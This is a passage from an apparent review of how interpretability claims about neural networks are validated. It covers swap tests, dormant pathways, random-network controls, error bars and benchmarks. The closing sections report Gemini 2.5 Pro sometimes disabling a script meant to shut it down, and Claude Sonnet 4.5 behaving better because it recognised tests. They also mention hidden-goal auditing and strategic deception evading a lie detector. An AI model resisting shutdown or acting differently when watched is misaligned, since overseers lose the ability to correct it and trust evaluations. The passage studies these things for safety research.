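Sasaki and colleagues also compared swaps for different variables on the same pairs of inputs. IIA was 89% for the differences in number and unit, 81% for the two converted lengths, and 78% for the four original numbers and unit sizes, where chance is 50%. This supports the idea that the model compares numbers and units separately, but it does not show that the comparison is crude, because the algorithm in the swap test added the exact differences, which always gives the right answer. The evidence for crude cues comes from the model's mistakes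 and its preferences between answers. In close cases, the exact differences explained only 6% of the variation in those preferences, far less than their signs alone did.

Sasaki and colleagues caution that they have not identified a unique mechanism, and that the model may also perform exact computation alongside the heuristics. A reasoning version of the model often converts the units correctly in its written reasoning.

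### Errors by the network and errors in the explanation

Suppose a model wrongly answers that 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m. It may have a variable for which length is greater, with the wrong value, in which case it misrepresents the lengths. Or it may have a variable for a weighted sum of cues and represent that sum correctly.

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a part of a system can represent a property only if it can also misrepresent it, so they cannot require the part to be right every time. But if every mismatch counted as the network's error, no proposed variable could ever be wrong. Researchers can try to tell a network's error from a wrongly chosen variable by testing how the network computes the variable and how it uses it. The network can reasonably be said to misrepresent which length is greater if earlier layers sometimes produce the state for "the first length is greater" on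 the wrong inputs, but later layers consistently treat it as having that meaning, whether the question asks for the longer or the shorter one. If later layers also treat the state as having a different meaning when the question changes, the researcher has probably proposed the wrong variable.

A test for misrepresentation needs inputs that the network gets wrong. Bucketing removes those inputs in its first step, so it can find where an explanation fits but is poorly suited to this test.

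### Whether something more exact remains to be found

An explanation might score imperfectly because researchers have not yet found the true variables, or because nothing simpler than the network itself is exact. The same uncertainty applies to the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders.

Beckers and colleagues show that an approximate abstraction can arise in two ways, which roughly match these views. A researcher may have a slightly wrong version of an algorithm that the system implements exactly. Or the system may only resemble a tidier one that implements the algorithm exactly, as a real gas resembles a collection of particles that collide without friction. Both produce an approximate fit, so a researcher cannot tell them apart from the score alone.

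Beckers and colleagues think that high-level scientific models are generally only approximate. They cite a model, learned from detailed measurements, of how winds affect sea temperatures in the Pacific. One of its states corresponded to El Niño, a recognised climate pattern, even though its predictions were inexact. The ideal gas law is also useful, although real gases deviate from it, partly because molecules take up space and attract each other. Correcting for these effects gives a better law, but still not an exact one. The part of a network that an explanation leaves out could likewise contain real variables without ever reducing to a short list of them.

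The two views predict different results when researchers refine an explanation. If a few variables are missing, adding them should remove most of the failures at once, as adding o4 did in the logic task. If only the full network is exact, accuracy should rise slowly as the explanation grows. The logic task is weak evidence about language models in general, because its designers trained the network on a short formula. The length comparisons fit the second view somewhat better, since even the best pair of variables left 11% of swaps unexplained. However, an untested variable might account for those swaps.

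A simpler, less accurate model can be the better explanation if its errors fall outside what it is meant to explain. For example, physicists can restrict the ideal gas law to gases in equilibrium. In the logic task, stopping at 78% would have been a mistake, because one more variable explained most of the failures. A safety team has less freedom to set cases aside, because the inputs an explanation leaves out may be the ones on which the network behaves dangerously.

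## How claims about causal variables are validated

An explanation can score well for the wrong reasons. Swapping activations may produce the predicted output through a pathway the network never otherwise uses, an untrained network may score as high as a trained one, and the sample may be too small to support the reported score. Researchers therefore need to know what each kind of test can show and how it can mislead.

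### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. Some users write prompts, called jailbreaks, to try to get around refusals.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Do certain activations predict refusal? | One can read refusal from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
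| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | The change would have worked in that run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

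Evidence from one level does not support claims at a higher one. Some counterfactual questions are easy to answer in neural networks because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with a single activation changed, while a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. But to test whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognised the request as harmful, a researcher first needs to know which activations amount to recognising harm.

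Joshi and colleagues list three common claims that go beyond the evidence for them. Researchers describe SAE features as the model's own concepts when they have shown only that a few active units can reconstruct the activations. They say a feature represents what its written description names when they have shown only that the description predicts which texts activate it. The evidence for both claims is correlational. Researchers also call a circuit the key cause of a behaviour because disabling it changes the behaviour on the tested prompts. This claim rests on an intervention, but other circuits might pass the same test.

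### Edits that open a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that even a successful swap can point to the wrong variable. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number *x* through three hidden neurons:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, y = 2h2 + h3

h1 varies with the input, but nothing reads it. h2 could affect the output, but it is zero on every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only h3 does the copying.

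If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the source activations minus the base activations are (4, 0, 4). Along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, all of this difference comes from h1, but swapping along that direction spreads it equally over h1 and h2 by adding (2, 2, 0). The hidden neurons change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction therefore has an IIA of 100%, although h3 still holds 1.

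A transformer's MLP layers can contain many directions that have no effect on the model's output. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can combine a direction that tracks the property but has no effect with a dormant direction that affects the answer when activated.

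Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect object task. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second, once in an MLP layer and once in the residual stream after it. They then removed the part of each direction that later weights map to zero. In the table, the gap is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the model's average preference reversed.

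| What they swapped | Reduction in the gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 47% | 4% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 14% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 128% | 63% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP layer had far more effect than swapping the whole layer, which is hard to explain if the layer normally carries the information. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect without the ignored part, so it is a much better candidate for a variable the model uses.

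Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several of the researchers who developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and call these cases facts about how networks distribute information. They consider a direction that changes 4% of answers a failed search rather than a misleading success. They also distrust the gap as a measure, because an edit that lowers the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the gap without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three that each remove half the gap could together change the answer.

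Wu and colleagues also argue that the check rejects good directions. In the copying network, removing the ignored part from h3 makes the swap from 5 into 1 give only 1.8. But the remaining part is shorter than length one and must be rescaled to length one for a swap along that direction, which makes the output 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same steps, because the output can depend on only one direction in this network. The copying network therefore can't show whether the check works.

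The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. Such a direction may only return the source's answer, and it was never required to work on any other facts.

On the indirect object task, the two groups' measurements agree. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The groups still disagree, partly about what makes a direction real. Makelov and colleagues accept that the misleading direction and h3 exchange roles if the coordinates of the copying network are rotated, but they reply that a similar change in a real model would have to mix activations from different components.

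### Edits that leave the normal range

In the copying network, the swap gave h2 a value that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is common. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the origin. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes is the only shape for which every possible combination of swapped coordinates stays within the normal range.

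Three common kinds of edit moved activations further from the normal distribution than ordinary variation would: adding an average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and applying Boundless DAS. Some experiments deliberately push activations further, multiplying a feature by up to 15.

An edit that pushes activations outside their normal range can be harmless. It has no effect downstream if the next weights map the change to zero. It is also harmless if it makes a positive number unusually large but later layers use only the sign. But an edit can also activate a pathway that is normally inactive, or change the model's behaviour in situations that the test doesn't cover. Whether this matters depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to steer the model may not care which pathway produces the behaviour, but it matters a great deal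 to someone who wants to know how the model normally computes its answer.

Grant and colleagues added a penalty for edited activations that differ from natural ones. With Boundless DAS on a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty brought edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. On artificial tasks, a version that penalised only differences along directions with causal effects also made interventions work better on new kinds of input. They present this as a first step because it reduces all differences from natural activations without identifying the harmful ones.

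### Parts that compensate for each other

Disabling an important component can make it look unimportant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, in which a network copies a binary input X into A and B and outputs 1 if either is 1. Setting only A or only B to 0 doesn't change the output, and a circuit with only A, one with only B, and one with both all reproduce it. But when X is 0, setting A to 1, the value it would have if X were 1, changes the output to 1. The circuit with only B doesn't reproduce this change, and the same test on B rules out the circuit with only A. Swapping in values from other inputs can therefore reveal structure that deletion misses, although in a larger network nobody knows in advance which swaps will be needed.

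In this example, B does the same thing whether or not A works. Language models also show self-repair, in which later components change their behaviour after researchers disable an earlier one. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a later head adds 1. If the later head adds 3 once the first is disabled, the score falls by only 1, which understates the first head's normal contribution. Researchers can avoid this when measuring a component's direct effect by holding later components at their original values, as path patching does.

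Hu and colleagues note that the amount of self-repair in language models varies between inputs, and describe similar problems in neuroscience. A zebra finch's song breaks down immediately when researchers temporarily silence a certain brain region, but it recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate breakdown partly reflects the disruption of other regions, so it doesn't show that the silenced region alone produces the song. In mice preparing a movement, activity in one brain area recovered quickly when researchers silenced one side of it, but not when they silenced both. Comparing the two results let the researchers distinguish between several kinds of organisation, and suggests that each side can restore the other.

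### Untrained networks as controls

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the lesson to neural networks. In a version of BERT with random weights, some activation patterns correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe needs a different control, which is to run the same analysis on many random versions of the network. With B random versions, the p-value is

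p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random versions match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The paper ran this test on three kinds of probe, using 100 random versions of the model for each. Sentiment probes on trained BERT did better than guessing in every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random versions in any layer. Part-of-speech probes were significantly better only in the middle layers. The third probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The model's word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than that.

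The trained network may still contain the information even if the test fails. A probe can extract information even from a random network, because the network gives different words different vectors, and words such as "awful" are strong clues to a review's sentiment. The control separates what the network computes from what a probe can extract from the input. Other controls, such as randomising one block, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained model, address narrower questions.

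Causal methods need the same control, since non-linear alignment maps reached perfect scores on untrained language models. But beating a random control is only weak evidence for a causal claim. Yavuz's neurons for capital cities did so even though they carried nothing specific to the answer. A random control also doesn't help to choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network.

### Error bars that allow early stopping

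Researchers usually report IIA as a single number, although they estimate it from a sample of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as an average over two stated distributions, one for inputs and one for interventions. If a researcher fixes the number of swaps *n* in advance, the true average lies within

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence and 1,000 swaps, this is 4.3 percentage points. For 64 swaps, the number in Dalton's test of the carry, it is 17 points, though tighter bounds exist for yes-or-no results.

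The formula fails if researchers check results as they come in and stop when the score looks good, because each check is another chance to get a high score by luck. Asiaee's simplest solution divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points, replacing δ with 6δ/(π²n²) at step *n*. These amounts never add up to more than δ, however long the experiment runs. The margin at 1,000 swaps grows to 9.5 points, but researchers can stop at any time. A more complex version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in Asiaee's experiments.

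The method also lets researchers look for failures by testing more of the inputs where they expect them. Suppose an explanation of addition fails more often when there is a carry, and carries make up 10% of the inputs the claim is about. A researcher tests 50 carries and 50 other cases, and finds 30 failures among the carries and 5 among the rest. The raw failure rate is 35%, which is too high because carries make up half the test. Weighting each carry by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each other case by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 gives an estimated failure rate of (30 × 0.2 + 5 × 1.8)/100 = 15% for the intended mixture.

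Asiaee applied the method to simplified versions of networks that recognize handwritten digits and to GPT-2 circuits for the indirect object task. The analysis confirmed some high scores but did not support some of the apparent differences between methods. The results also depended on the interventions. Swapping each variable with a probability of 10% tests a much weaker claim than swapping each with a probability of 50%, so a score means little without the swap probability. The error bars cover only sampling variation and do not rule out dormant pathways or rival explanations.

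### Circuits with guarantees

Some researchers want to prove that a circuit matches the full network instead of testing it on sampled inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits that match the network on every input in a continuous region, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use verification software to look for any input in the region on which the two outputs differ by more than a set amount. If the software proves that none exists, the guarantee covers all of the region's infinitely many inputs. A second guarantee covers every value that the parts outside the circuit can take when the input varies within the region.

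Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" can mean several things. In their example, six components each compute something from two binary inputs, and the network combines them with XOR:

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2, v6 = 0

A proof that a circuit is faithful and has no unnecessary parts doesn't prove that it is the only such circuit. In one example, a network's output is always x2. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} gives this output, and removing any one component breaks it. But v2 and v3 cancel each other, so removing both leaves a working circuit, {v1}. The circuit {v2, v4} also works, and no smaller part of it does.

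So far, these guarantees cover standard vision models from research on network verification, which are far smaller than current language models. The search takes a lot of computation because it may have to call the verifier for every component it considers removing. Finding a circuit that breaks whenever any one component is removed can take a number of calls that grows with the square of the number of components.

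Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee that works for larger models, including GPT-2 Small and the image model ViT-B/16. They guarantee that the circuit stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces a few of the examples used to find it. Their method repeats an existing circuit search on many random subsets of the examples, and keeps only components whose inclusion or exclusion is consistent. If each subset omits every example with probability *p*, and a decision needs more than a share τ of the votes, it is safe against

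r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*⌋

changes. With both *p* and τ at 0.9, *r* is 4. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, since the votes come from a finite number of subsets.

Circuits found this way had up to 80% fewer connections in language tasks, with the same or better accuracy. In image tasks, they were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images, which suggests that the discarded components often reflected quirks of the original examples. But a stable result can still be incorrect, since a search that always returned the same wrong circuit would pass a stability test.

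### Tests with known answers

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark for judging whether a new method is an improvement. It covers four tasks and five models and has two tracks. The first track tests how well methods find the components and connections that matter for a task. Methods that estimate each connection's effect and methods that learn which connections to keep did best. The second track tests how well methods find where a model stores a given variable. DAS did best, and SAE features were no better than plain neurons.

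This result is serious for SAEs because researchers developed them to find better units than neurons. However, DAS has an advantage in this test because researchers train it to produce the same changes in behaviour that the benchmark measures.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. The competition scored the circuit track by how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduced the model's behaviour, and the variable track by whether changing the variable altered the behaviour as expected. Combining several circuit methods improved results, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. Using non-linear functions to locate variables also improved results substantially, but this gain is hard to interpret because the functions may have done part of the computation themselves.

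The benchmark compares methods on variables that people have proposed for pretrained models, so it cannot confirm that those variables are the right ones. Researchers can check whether variables are right in networks with a known algorithm, such as those that Sutter and colleagues trained to use And-Or-And or And-Or, though these networks usually have a tidier structure than ordinary training would produce.

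Researchers can also test methods on a model with a secret they planted instead of a known algorithm. In one exercise, researchers fine-tuned a language model to pursue a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. This is closer to what a safety team would have to do, but discovering the goal does not show that they found the variables that produce it.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

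Variables that a model really uses should help to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two methods for predicting whether a model's answers would be correct. One uses interventions to check whether the model computes the key variables on a given input, and the other makes predictions from the variables' values. On new kinds of input, both did better than methods that used internal features without regard to their causal role.

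SAE features have done less well. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to generalise better than ordinary probes because they would be easier to interpret, but the classifiers mostly did not. Being easy to interpret is different from having the right causal role, and work by Huang and colleagues suggests that causal role matters more for prediction.

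### Usefulness or faithful explanation

Disappointing results with SAEs were one reason the same team changed its approach in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda (2025) presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now tries the simplest methods first and tests its work on "proxy tasks", which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for a safety goal.

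Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a full explanation of the model, and SAEs did not beat the simpler method. The Google DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read its written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they rewrote the prompt to give shutdown priority, the model complied every time.

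The team regrets judging SAEs for so long by their reconstruction error. Nobody knew how much error was acceptable, so the team couldn't tell from a lower error what the features were good for. It still values SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for. It also accepts that a proxy task can test understanding, for example by checking a surprising prediction that follows from an explanation.

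Other researchers still aim for faithful explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), argue that networks contain explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is a well-defined question. They have also proposed criteria, such as simplicity, for choosing between explanations that fit equally well. Hu and colleagues want a logic of inference that connects individual findings. Researchers would first learn what each part does, then work out how the parts depend on one another and test what stays the same in other conditions. Successes on separate practical tasks would not necessarily add up to knowledge in this way.

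The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. The Google DeepMind team says that part of the field should still pursue ambitious work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also favours a pragmatic approach, but warns that even a practical benchmark can produce false discoveries if it has no random control or error bars. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers need causal analysis to know when success on a proxy task should carry over to another setting.

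A safety team needs a faithful explanation more when it can't test the behaviour it cares about. Subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5 was useful because the test results showed the effect. By contrast, the Google DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could pass every available test and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.
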